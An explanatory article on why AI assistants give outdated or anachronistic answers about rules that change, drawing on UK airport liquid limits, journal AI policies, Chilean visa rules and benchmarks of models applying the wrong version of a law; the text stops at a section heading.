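# How AI assistants should answer questions about institutional rules that change over time

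## Why do an assistant's answers about rules go out of date?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge collection of text to continue a document or conversation plausibly. People ask assistants about institutional rules, such as what they can take through airport security or whether a journal accepts text written with AI. Governments, companies and publishers can revise these rules at any time, but the model stays as it was when its training ended, so an answer that was right when the model learned it can be wrong by the time someone relies on it.

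### How a rule reaches the answer

Most of what a model can state about a rule comes from its training text, such as web pages, books, news reports and forum posts. Nobody sorts this text by when each rule applied. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the text better, and a rule that appears on ten thousand pages tends to influence the model more than one that appears on ten. The training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the *training cutoff*, and developers seldom train a finished model on newer text. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that doing so is often impractical for large models and can damage what the model has already learned.

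A model has no clock. When an assistant gives today's date correctly, this is usually because the company running it has included the date in the instructions that precede the conversation. Otherwise, the model can only guess the date from its training text.

Many assistants can also use *retrieval*, which means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. This gives the model newer text, but only if something triggers the search. A question about shampoo in a cabin bag contains no word like "currently" or "this year", and Pęzik and colleagues warn that even models with search may fail to recognise such a question as time-sensitive, or may get incomplete results.

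UK airports began limiting liquids in hand luggage to 100ml containers in 2006, and Edinburgh Airport dropped the limit in July 2025. Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024, and a traveller asks it in June 2025 about the liquids limit for a flight from Edinburgh on 20 July.

| Date | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | The 100ml limit takes effect | Start of its validity interval |
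| December 2024 | The model's training text ends | Training cutoff |
| 1 June 2025 | The traveller asks | Question date |
| 7 July 2025 | Edinburgh announces the end of the limit | End of one validity interval, start of the next |
| 20 July 2025 | The traveller flies | Date at issue |

The *question date* is the day the person asks. The *date at issue* is the day for which the rule matters, here the day of the flight. The *validity interval* of a version of a rule runs from the day it takes effect to the day it is replaced or repealed. On 1 June, the model's answer of 100ml matches the rule in force, as would the airport's website if the assistant looked there. For the flight, 100ml is a *stale answer*, meaning that it gives a version that was once in force but is not in force on the date at issue. Neither a newer model nor a search on the question date would have helped, unless the search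 had found news of the coming change.

### The life of a rule

A rule passes through several stages, and training data can include text from any of them. A ministry or company announces what it intends to do, and a body with the authority adopts a text. The text then comes into force, though some duties may start to bind only later. The same body may then amend the text, postpone duties that have not yet started, suspend duties that have, and eventually repeal the text. Local exceptions can apply at any stage. Announcements tend to get more press coverage than the amendments that follow, although announcements are the least reliable guide to what will be in force.

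For example, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, became law in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the date on which most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would begin to apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that date, and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

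Suppose a user asks a model in September 2026 whether the duties apply, and the model's training text ends before the postponement. The planned date appears many times in that text, and today's date appears in the model's instructions. Combining the two produces the false answer "yes, since 2 August". Having the correct date makes the answer worse here, since without it the model might at least have described the duties as still to come. The duties never began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the model is presenting an old plan as a fact rather than repeating a fact that has gone out of date.

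### Liquids in hand luggage at UK airports

The liquids limit has gone through nearly every stage in that list, some of them twice. It began after police uncovered a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with explosives in soft-drink containers. Calder, travel correspondent of *The Independent*, recounts in the regularly updated history *Airport security rules* how airlines learned in the early hours of 10 August 2006 that passengers could take little more than a purse or wallet into the cabin. Three months later the authorities allowed containers of up to 100ml in a clear one-litre bag, and described the limit as temporary.

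In 2019 Boris Johnson promised to relax the limit on liquids in hand luggage at major UK airports by 2022. On 15 December 2022 the government set a new deadline of June 2024 for airports to install 3D baggage scanners, which would let passengers carry liquids in containers of up to 2 litres. The announcement, *Passengers to benefit from biggest shake-up of airport security rules in decades* (2022), also told passengers to follow the existing rules until further notice. A reader or a model could easily retain the headline and the deadline but not that instruction.

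Some airports met the deadline. London City and Teesside had been using the new scanners for over a year, according to Calder, and Highlands and Islands Airports (HIAL), which runs airports in the north of Scotland, moved to 2 litres on 1 June 2024. Six days later, the Department for Transport's *DfT statement on airport liquid restrictions* (2024) announced that the 100ml limit would return from one minute past midnight on 9 June at Newcastle, Leeds Bradford, London City, Aberdeen, Southend and Teesside, which together handled around 6% of UK air passengers. The department called this temporary as well. Bristol Airport postponed its plan to drop the limit on 14 June, Travelling for Business reported in *Warning issued as liquid restrictions temporarily reinstated at six UK airports* (2024).

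The department's statement also contained a mistake, or at least an omission. According to its background notes, airports other than the six had not changed the old limit, but HIAL's airports had. HIAL's *Changes to Security Procedures* (2024), a notice dated 10 June, told passengers that its airports had gone back to 100ml the day before. The 2-litre limit had been in force there for eight days. Someone who had a bottle confiscated at Inverness, a HIAL airport, on 5 June 2024 and wants to dispute it needs to know the limit in force that week. Both the department's statement and the current limit at Inverness would mislead them.

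From the summer of 2025 the limit ended one airport at a time, as inspectors approved each airport's equipment. The department told airports about this without issuing a press release, according to the travel blog Head for Points (2025). Birmingham was the first large airport to change. Edinburgh followed. The notice on Edinburgh Airport's site is undated, but a copy of the release from Edinburgh Airport (2025) on a trade website is dated 7 July. Gatwick's change is harder to date. Under an earlier notice, London Gatwick let passengers leave liquids in their bags but kept the 100ml limit. By July 2025 several readers of Head for Points were reporting that the airport accepted 2 litres without publicising it. The current page, London Gatwick's *Security screening*, allows 2 litres except in metal or double-walled containers, and gives no start date.

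Heathrow came next, announcing in *Heathrow Completes £1bn Tech Upgrade to Deliver Its Fastest, Smoothest Security Yet* (23 January 2026) that passengers in all terminals could leave liquids in their bags. Calder counts it among the airports that have relaxed the 100ml limit. Manchester had installed the same kind of scanner but was still confiscating yoghurts in July because it was waiting for approval from the Civil Aviation Authority, the aviation regulator. The limit was still 100ml at most UK airports, according to Manchester Airport's *Scissors, toy guns, yoghurts and a baseball bat among items confiscated* (2026). Jersey, which is not part of the UK, still had the "temporary" rule on its twentieth anniversary in August 2026 and had no specific plans to lift it, as Innes (2026) reported in *'Temporary' security restriction remains in force at Jersey Airport*.

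So there is no longer a single UK rule, and published summaries disagree. Baker, in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, says most airports allow 2 litres and names seven that do. The government's guidance, *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports*, gives the limit as 100ml at most airports and 2 litres at some. Houghton (2026), in *A full list of all the UK airports*, lists eighteen airports under the old limit and eight under the new one, with Bournemouth in both lists. The government's wording looks right if you count airports, though Baker may have a point if you count passengers, since Heathrow and Gatwick allow 2 litres. A model that retrieves only one of these pages will get a clear answer and no sign that the others disagree. Every version also has exceptions. The government's guidance, for example, allows baby food and essential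 medical liquids through at all UK airports in containers of up to 2 litres.

### A journal changes its mind

Private organisations can reverse their rules faster and with less formality. In January 2023 the editor-in-chief of *Science* published an editorial barring text generated by ChatGPT or any other AI tool, according to Manusights' *Science AI Policy*, a commercial guide for authors. The *Science* journals dropped the ban about ten months later, on 16 November 2023, as Times Higher Education reported in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors could now use AI in writing a manuscript if they acknowledged it and, according to EdCentral's repost of the report, disclosed the full prompt and the version of the tool. The permission has held since then. MIT Communication Lab (2023), in a guide that it updated in November 2026, lists *Science* among the many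 publishers that accept AI-generated text with disclosure.

The ban at *Science* lasted ten months, long enough to be reported in scholarly work. Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* compares publishers' policies and reports that only *Science* forbade the use of AI in writing articles, then adds that *Science* "now permits" it. Both rules appear in the same paragraph of training text, and only the word "now" shows which is current. A conference policy may apply to only a single year's meeting. *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023), from the large machine-learning conference ICML, prohibited text produced entirely by language models in papers for ICML 2023. A model that repeats this rule without the year presents an expired rule as a current one.

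### Why the stated cutoff is a poor guide

Developers often publish a training cutoff, but even if the date is accurate, a model may not reliably know about rule changes made shortly before it. By the end of 2025, pages about the 100ml liquid limit at Edinburgh Airport had been accumulating on the web for more than eighteen years, and pages about its end for less than six months. Most of the old pages stay online. A model with a December 2025 cutoff has in some sense been trained on the change, but more of its training text describes the old limit.

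Some evidence suggests that old text in training data makes a model's knowledge less current in general. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Pęzik and colleagues summarise, measured how well models predict text from different dates and found that their "effective" cutoffs differed from the expected ones. They traced the difference to outdated pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, and to failures to remove duplicate documents. Their method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

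Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to estimate cutoffs by testing models on news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them. By hand, they selected 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could readily have predicted before the event, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. This left about seven questions for each week of the period. Each tested model answers every question and may write "I don't know". A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

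The team then lines the grades up by the date of the event and looks for sudden drops. The algorithm, PELT, chooses the break dates that minimise

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ₊₁ + βm

where m is the number of breaks, each C measures how poorly a single constant level fits the grades in one segment, and β is a penalty for every extra break, which keeps the algorithm from fitting noise. It does not need to know the number of breaks in advance, so it can find several partial cutoffs in one model.

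| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks in its grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
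| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps between the dates matter more than the dates themselves. For GPT-4o, all the columns agree. For GPT-OSS-120B, the stated cutoff is ten months later than the point where its grades drop sharply, and the date the model gives when asked is two years too early. Asking a model for its cutoff is therefore a bad way to find out. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its stated cutoff is nearly right as an end point, but doesn't reflect the almost two years of patchier knowledge before it.

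Pęzik and colleagues found the early break, in February 2023, in more than a dozen models from nine developers. They suggest that it may reflect separate phases of training. This is possible, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. Something the models share, such as the mix of questions or the public web text, seems a more likely cause. Either way, the models' knowledge of later events is weaker.

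The models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions beyond their last break. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of these questions and Grok-4 declined 77%. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%. Most of the answers it gave were wrong, and its average grade was 0.19 out of 2.

LLMLagBench tests models on news stories that were each covered by ten outlets on average. Few airport notices or journal policies get that much coverage, so a model's knowledge of rules may well become sparse at an earlier date than its knowledge of celebrity deaths, though the benchmark cannot settle this. Pęzik and colleagues describe one case involving a rule, in which they asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for intervention. The EU had made that level its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge ended. The model used older, laxer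 American thresholds, so it may have had the wrong jurisdiction as well as the wrong year, and its answer gave no indication that the information might be out of date.

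## What mistakes do assistants make when a rule has changed?

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, got stuck at an airport in Chile and missed a conference in early 2025 after ChatGPT wrongly told him he did not need a visa, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents. An Australian minister repeated the story in DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily*, a transcript from the foreign ministry, and cited Pollard's own social media post as the source. The account therefore ultimately comes from Pollard, and the OECD's entry does not include his question or name the model that answered it.

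Chile's rule had changed, but years earlier.

| Period | What Chile required of Australian tourists |
|---|---|
| Until 15 December 2019 | A fee of US$117 on arrival at Santiago airport |
| From 16 December 2019 | No fee and no visa |
| From May 2020 (planned date) | An e-visa, obtained before travel |
| From 17 September 2025 | No fee and no visa |

The dates up to 2020 come from the Embassy of Chile in Australia's *Reciprocity Fee*, a notice that predates the e-visa. It gives 9 May 2020 as the starting date, while Executive Traveller's *Chile scraps entry fee for Aussies, but plans new e-visa* gives 16 May. Chile Travel (2025), the country's tourism site, reported the end of the visa requirement. Australian Frequent Flyer's *Chile Removes Visa Requirement for Australians* says the Chilean consulate in Sydney posted the news in Spanish.

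ChatGPT's answer would have been right in early 2020, was wrong when Pollard travelled, and became right again about six months later. The training cutoff can't explain the mistake, because GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025, has a cutoff of October 2023, well after the planned start of the e-visa. Old web pages may have outweighed newer ones, as they could with the liquids limit, or the model may have guessed from similar countries.

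Web pages can be of little help when a rule has changed. A site of UNAM, Mexico's national university, has a visa page for a conference in Santiago in November 2025. According to the page, Australians can enter without a visa, like citizens of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and no longer pay the fee. That was true in early 2020 and on the days of the conference, but false for years in between. A model trained on this text without its date has no way to determine which period it describes.

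### Stale and anachronistic answers

Pollard got a stale answer. Now that Chile has dropped the visa requirement, an assistant can make the opposite mistake. If he asks today whether officials were right to stop him, an assistant that looks up Chile's current entry rules will find that Australians need no visa, and may tell him that the officials were wrong. This is an *anachronistic answer*, one that gives a version of the rule that took effect only after the date at issue.

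A newer model or a live search makes stale answers less likely. Both do little to prevent anachronistic answers and may encourage them, because the text they add is mostly about the current rule.

Some bad travel advice is incomplete rather than out of date. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports that a Spanish couple asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa for Puerto Rico, and it said no. Airline staff then kept them off the flight because they had no ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires of visitors who come without a visa. Counting such cases as stale would exaggerate how often assistants give outdated answers.

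Many people run this risk. DFAT surveyed 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30 and found that about one in three had used AI to plan overseas travel. Smartraveller, its travel advice site, reports that 28% used it for visas and entry requirements, presumably 28% of those who planned with AI. It also reports that 82% are likely to cross-check what AI tells them, though some may not follow through.

### How a German study tested both mistakes

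*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measured how often assistants make each mistake when answering questions about German statutes. The paper calls the two mistakes *post-cutoff staleness* and *recency bias*.

In one question, a tenant emails the landlord on 20 February 2025 to object to a notice of termination. The landlord rejects the objection because it is not a letter signed by hand. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right, since section 574b of the German Civil Code required the tenant to object in writing. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only "text form", which an email satisfies. The objection is therefore valid, but anyone who applies the old text will conclude that it is invalid.

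Prior and colleagues took past versions of six federal statutes, covering civil, criminal, tax, building and commercial matters, from buzer.de, a private website that publishes each version with its dates. Germany has no official machine-readable equivalent. A program picked a random section that had changed after 1 November 2024 and paired the new text with the text it replaced. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview then judged whether the change was substantive, such as a change to a deadline or an amount. If it was, the model wrote a short case set after the change and a reference answer.

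For questions about past events, the team did the reverse, so that the current law gives the wrong answer. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample on 3 March 2017 from a motorist who smells of alcohol, without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful then but would have been lawful from 24 August 2017. Another group of questions combines several sections of a statute. In one of these, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, and the cap is now €1.5 million.

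Gemini wrote 697 questions, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected 385 of them. They rejected questions where the amendment was merely editorial, where both versions of the law led to the same result, where several questions were combined into one, or where the answer provided was legally wrong. This left 312 questions: 115 about events after a recent amendment, 113 about events before an amendment, and 84 about earlier events that involve several sections. Because more than half of the questions failed the check, a similar test built without experts could contain many flawed questions.

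### Retrieval restricted to the right date

The team ran the models in four settings. In the plainest, the model had only the question and its instructions. In another it could search the web. The remaining two used *date-filtered retrieval*, which works as follows:

1. A text pattern finds the date of the events in the question.
2. The program discards every version of every section that was not in force on that date. If a version takes effect on day s and its replacement takes effect on day e, the program keeps it for date at issue d only if s ≤ d < e.
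3. The model names the statute that the question is about.
4. The program looks for the relevant sections among the versions that remain. One variant converts the question and the legal texts into lists of numbers, which lie close together when the texts are similar in meaning, and takes the six closest passages. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
5. The model receives the full text of those sections and writes its answer.

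In the tenant's case, the filter removes the version of section 574b that required a letter. The model may still retain that version from training, but it receives only the correct text.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded every answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. A legal expert graded 192 of the answers separately. The two sets of grades agreed well overall (a correlation of 0.85), though less well for answers written without date-filtered retrieval.

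For the 115 questions about events after an amendment, the team used two models whose training ended before the changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The percentages below show how many answers received full marks, and the ranges cover the two variants of date-filtered retrieval.

| Model | Setting | Right outcome | Right reasoning | Right version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
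| GPT-5.1 | No documents | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Date-filtered | 83% | 46–50% | 73–75% | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No documents | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Date-filtered | 83–87% | 50–51% | 70–71% | 0–2 |

GPT-5.1's 40% score without documents does not reflect partial knowledge of the new law, since many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get half of those right. A model that knew only the old law, even perfectly, would do worse than guessing, because the team chose cases in which the amendment changes the result. None of the 115 answers earned full marks for reasoning, so even those with the right outcome gave faulty reasons.

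Both models were told to reply with a fixed sentence if they lacked the information to answer. Claude did so 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did, which complicates the comparison between them. GPT-5.1 got 46 outcomes right and 69 wrong or partly wrong, while Claude got 28 right and 65 wrong or partly wrong. Claude was right much less often, but it also misled the user slightly less often. That matters because a tenant may move out after a confident wrong answer, but will probably ask someone else if the assistant declines to answer.

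The 22 refusals are still weak evidence that Claude could tell which rules had changed. The same instructions told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, but none were provided in this setting. A model that followed that instruction literally would have declined every question.

Web search helped Claude a good deal but GPT-5.1 very little. GPT-5.1 applied the right version in 17% of its answers with search available and 14% without. Both models could choose whether to search, so some of these answers may have involved no search. Date-filtered retrieval did far better for both models, regardless of how it looked up sections. Accuracy dropped substantially when the team removed the date filter on a subset of questions, though they give no figures. Even with the filter, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

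The team used models that were newer at the time for past events. The table shows the share of correct outcomes on the 113 questions about a single section.

| Model | No documents | Web search | Date-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

DeepSeek V3.2 improved little when it had the right documents. On questions that combine several sections, GPT-5.2's score fell to between 57% and 62% with date-filtered retrieval, partly because it declined to answer more often. In one variant, it declined 20 of the 84 questions even though it had documents.

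Prior and colleagues describe their evidence on whether these models favour newer law as mixed. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, but the team found no significant difference in the other settings. The test is also indirect, since older law could be harder simply because less of it is online. A better test would record which version of the law the model applied when it applied the wrong one.

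### Old disputes, new law

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that test on Chinese court cases. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced older statutes, including those on contracts, property and inheritance. Courts generally decide a dispute under the law in force when the events happened, so a court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 will usually apply the old law.

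Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and lists the provisions that apply. The provisions that the court cited serve as the answer key. The score for a case is

(provisions that the model and the court both name, in the same version) ÷ (provisions that either of them names)

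Suppose the court relied on the old versions of provisions A and B. The model cites the old version of A, the new version of B, and an irrelevant provision C. Only the first of these three citations counts as correct, so the score is 1/3.

Because testing every model on every judgment would have been expensive, each model answered 100 cases from each half in each of four rounds. The results are therefore based on a few hundred cases per model. The last column below gives the score on old-law cases when the instructions included a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the new law applies to earlier events.

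| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

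All nine models scored at least 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an old statute governed, and at most 14% were the reverse. This is much stronger evidence of anachronistic answers than the German study offers.

Ignorance of the old law doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers asked the models whether each of 50 provisions came from the Code or from the statute before it, the models got 88% to 100% right, where guessing would give 50%. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when the Code applies to earlier events, although that test had only 16 questions. The models mostly had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it when given a case.

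More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 at every effort level tested. Scores on three reasoning benchmarks barely correlated with scores on old-law cases, with rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19. With the reminder, the correlations rose to between 0.47 and 0.70. They are rough, since they rest on only 10 to 13 model configurations, but they fit the idea that capable models can work out which law applies when prompted to.

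The reminder did not always help. A version of Qwen3-30B that answers without first writing out its reasoning had the best old-law score of any configuration in the main experiment, at 0.29. Its score fell to 0.26 with the reminder and to 0.16 with a longer hint that also summarised the legal rules.

The researchers also measured how sure four of the models were as they reasoned about versions. At each word that concerned a law's name or its period of effect, they calculated the entropy

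H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. H is zero when the model is certain of what comes next and grows as the probability spreads over more options. With the longer hint, Qwen3-30B's average entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.46 while its score rose from 0.02 to 0.45. Huang and colleagues suggest that hints lead models to reconsider a choice they would otherwise make too quickly. The measurement is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since uncertainty about the next word is not the same as weighing two laws.

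The researchers gave hints only on old-law cases, so the experiments could not show whether a hint simply pushed a model towards old law, which would raise its score on those cases and lower it on new-law cases. Their extra tests of newer models, run without hints, suggest that gains on one kind of case can come partly at the expense of the other. When GPT-5.6 Luna went from answering without reasoning to its second-highest effort setting, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.36 on old-law cases but fell from 0.80 to 0.61 on new-law cases.

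Those extra tests also show how quickly these scores go out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 on old-law cases at maximum effort, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best score among the newer models was 0.41, by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more models, which may well do better. Every newer model in the extra tests still did worse on old-law cases than on new-law ones.

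### Naming the version in force

Models have more trouble when the questions go beyond one large, famous reform like the Chinese Civil Code and they must recall the version themselves instead of choosing between two options. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese law and a date, and asked which version was in force. One of the 452 questions is about the Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998, when the original version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash did best, scoring 61% with its reasoning mode on. GPT-5.4 scored 60% without reasoning and 59% with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58% and DeepSeek-R1 48%. The smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, LegalOne-8B, DISC-LawLLM-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did worse still.

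In 85% of the errors, on average, the model named the right law but the wrong version. GPT-5.4 mostly left the version out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained for legal work, mostly invented an amendment that did not belong there. Omissions are hard to interpret because the instructions were to give only the law's name for the original version, so GPT-5.4 may have been cautious or may have been giving outdated answers.

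The same models did much better when they were given a version and a date and only had to say whether that version was in force. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of these questions right and GPT-5.4 got 91%. Models seem better at checking a version than at recalling one, which is a reason to give them a list of versions to choose from. This also limits what the tests on the Civil Code can show, because a model may correctly state the law before and after a famous reform but fail to recall that a smaller law has changed four times.

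### From statutes to airport notices

Statutes are unusually easy to filter by date because each version has a starting date, and a website such as buzer.de can put the versions in order. The date filter works on section 574b because the new text has a recorded starting date of 1 January 2025, but it would not work on Gatwick's liquids rule because the airport's page gives no starting date. A filter for airport notices would have to guess the missing dates or discard the undated pages, and either choice would sometimes remove the right answer.

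The German questions also include the date of every event, so a simple text pattern can find it. A traveller who asks about shampoo mentions no date, so the system has to assume the question is about the day it was asked, or ask the traveller. The 83% to 87% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for date-filtered retrieval than to what an ordinary assistant would achieve on venue rules, at least with those two models.

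Which mistake does more harm depends on what people ask. Lawyers often need old versions of rules because courts deal with past events. Travellers and authors mostly ask about today or the near future, so the main danger for them is an outdated answer. They need the old version once something has gone wrong. Suppose a researcher submitted a paper to *Science* in March 2023 and is now accused of using ChatGPT to write it. The journal now allows this with disclosure but didn't then, so an assistant that quotes the current policy would give the researcher a false defence. Such questions are probably rare, but the people who ask them are often already in a dispute.

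The preference for newer law may not carry over either. Lawyers and officials have written a great deal about the Civil Code since 2021, so the new version may be better known than the old one. For the liquids limit at Edinburgh, the old version is better known. If models favour the version their training text covers most, they would cite the Code too often and also say 100ml too often. If they favour the version they identify as current, they would say 100ml only when they had missed the change. None of the three studies separates these explanations, but researchers could do so by asking about past dates for rules whose current version has had little coverage.

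A date filter also works only if the assistant knows which date counts, and Huang and colleagues point out that this can be the hard part. Under the Chinese rules, if a contract runs from 2019 to 2022, a dispute about its performance in 2020 falls under the old law, and a dispute about its performance in 2022 falls under the Code. Statutes often include transitional rules that settle such questions, but private policies often don't. *Science* lifted its ban on 16 November 2023, and an author who submitted a paper that October and revised it in December could reasonably ask which policy applied. The dates when each policy was in force don't settle this on their own, and an assistant that has found no transitional rule should tell the author so instead of picking a date.

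## Can a model tell which rules have probably changed?

A model's training text doesn't include rule changes made after the text ends, but the model can estimate how likely such changes are. Someone returning from two years abroad makes a similar estimate when they expect higher bus fares but the same voting age. The estimate depends on how much time has passed and on the rule's *volatility*, meaning how likely the rule is to change within a given time.

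### The simplest estimate

The simplest approach is to assume that a rule is equally likely to change in every month, no matter how long it has already stood. Its chance of surviving then shrinks by the same proportion each month, which gives

chance the answer is still right = chance it was right at the cutoff × exp(−gap ÷ mean lifetime)

The mean lifetime is the average time between changes to such a rule. The gap is the time from the training cutoff to the date the question is about, so the gap for a trip six months from now includes those six months.

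Suppose a model was 90% likely to have a rule right at its cutoff, and the question is about a date 18 months later. If such rules last 3 years on average, the chance that the answer is still right is 0.9 × exp(−1.5 ÷ 3), or about 0.55. If they last 30 years on average, the chance is about 0.86.

| Mean lifetime | 6-month gap | 18-month gap | 3-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
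| 3 years | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 6 years | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 30 years | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The estimate also depends on which cutoff is used. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge of the news dropped off ten months before its stated cutoff, so a gap of 18 months from the stated cutoff is really 28 months. With a mean lifetime of 3 years, that lowers the estimate from 0.55 to 0.41. The formula does not apply to dates before the cutoff, where the main risk is an anachronistic answer.

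### How long do rules last?

Few people have measured how long rules last. The closest thing to data on venue rules comes from research on organisations. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, followed a German bank's personnel rules from the end of 1970 to the end of 1988, and an international manufacturer's quality-management rules from 1992 to 2000. They studied whether one change makes another more likely. They did not report a mean lifetime, but their counts are enough to calculate one.

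| | Rules | Changes | Months observed, summed over all rules | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 246 | 655 | 23,877 | 3.0 years |
| Manufacturer | 79 | 99 | 6,954 | 5.9 years |

Dividing the total time by the number of changes properly accounts for rules that never changed. An average over only the replaced versions would leave out the most durable rules and be too short.

The bank's figure may still be too high. In November 1989 the bank redesigned its whole rulebook, merging, rewriting and abolishing rules. Beck and colleagues stopped their count at the end of 1988 because the coming redesign had set off unusual activity well in advance. That suited their purposes, but it left out the period when an old answer was most likely to be wrong. *Weber and legal rule evolution*, which covers every section of a regional water law over 90 years, describes a similar pattern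 of gradual expansion followed by rapid collapse. Changes to rules in the same rulebook tend to come together, so an assistant that learns one rule has changed has reason to doubt its memory of the others.

Some statutes go unchanged for much longer. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) rechecked 3,729 questions that they had written earlier about Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code. After two years, 2.3% of the citations in the answers no longer matched the law. Under the formula above, that implies a mean lifetime of about 86 years, but two years is a short period to extrapolate from, and one big reform would change the estimate a lot. The type of law also matters. Parliament had amended 25% of the cited sections of the civil code at some point, compared with 72% of the cited sections in a smaller set of tax questions.

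An answer that depends on several rules goes out of date faster than any one of them. If it needs three rules that each last 30 years on average and change independently, the answer lasts 10 years on average. This probably partly explains why Thai court decisions go out of date so much faster than single citations. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of the cases from the 2010s cited a section that was rewritten within five years.

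There appears to be no published estimate of this kind for venue rules, fee schedules or website policies. Individual cases vary too widely to help much, since the 100ml limit lasted more than eighteen years at Edinburgh and the 2-litre limit lasted eight days at Inverness. The bank's figure of 3 years could be a substitute, but it comes from one company's internal rules several decades ago.

Even a good average would mislead if it combined rules that change at different rates. Suppose half of a venue's rules last 1 year on average and half last 30 years. Counting all the changes together gives a mean lifetime of about 1.9 years, and so an estimate of 0.41 for every rule after 18 months. The estimate should be 0.20 for the short-lived rules and 0.86 for the long-lived ones.

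A rule's own history can help separate the two. At the bank, rules with more past changes were more likely to change again. But when Beck and colleagues controlled for some rules being inherently more changeable than others, each change made the next one less likely. They take this as a sign that revision improves a rule. The first pattern is still the useful one for guessing which rules have changed, because a long list of amendments marks a rule as volatile. At the manufacturer, that pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

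### Where a constant rate goes wrong

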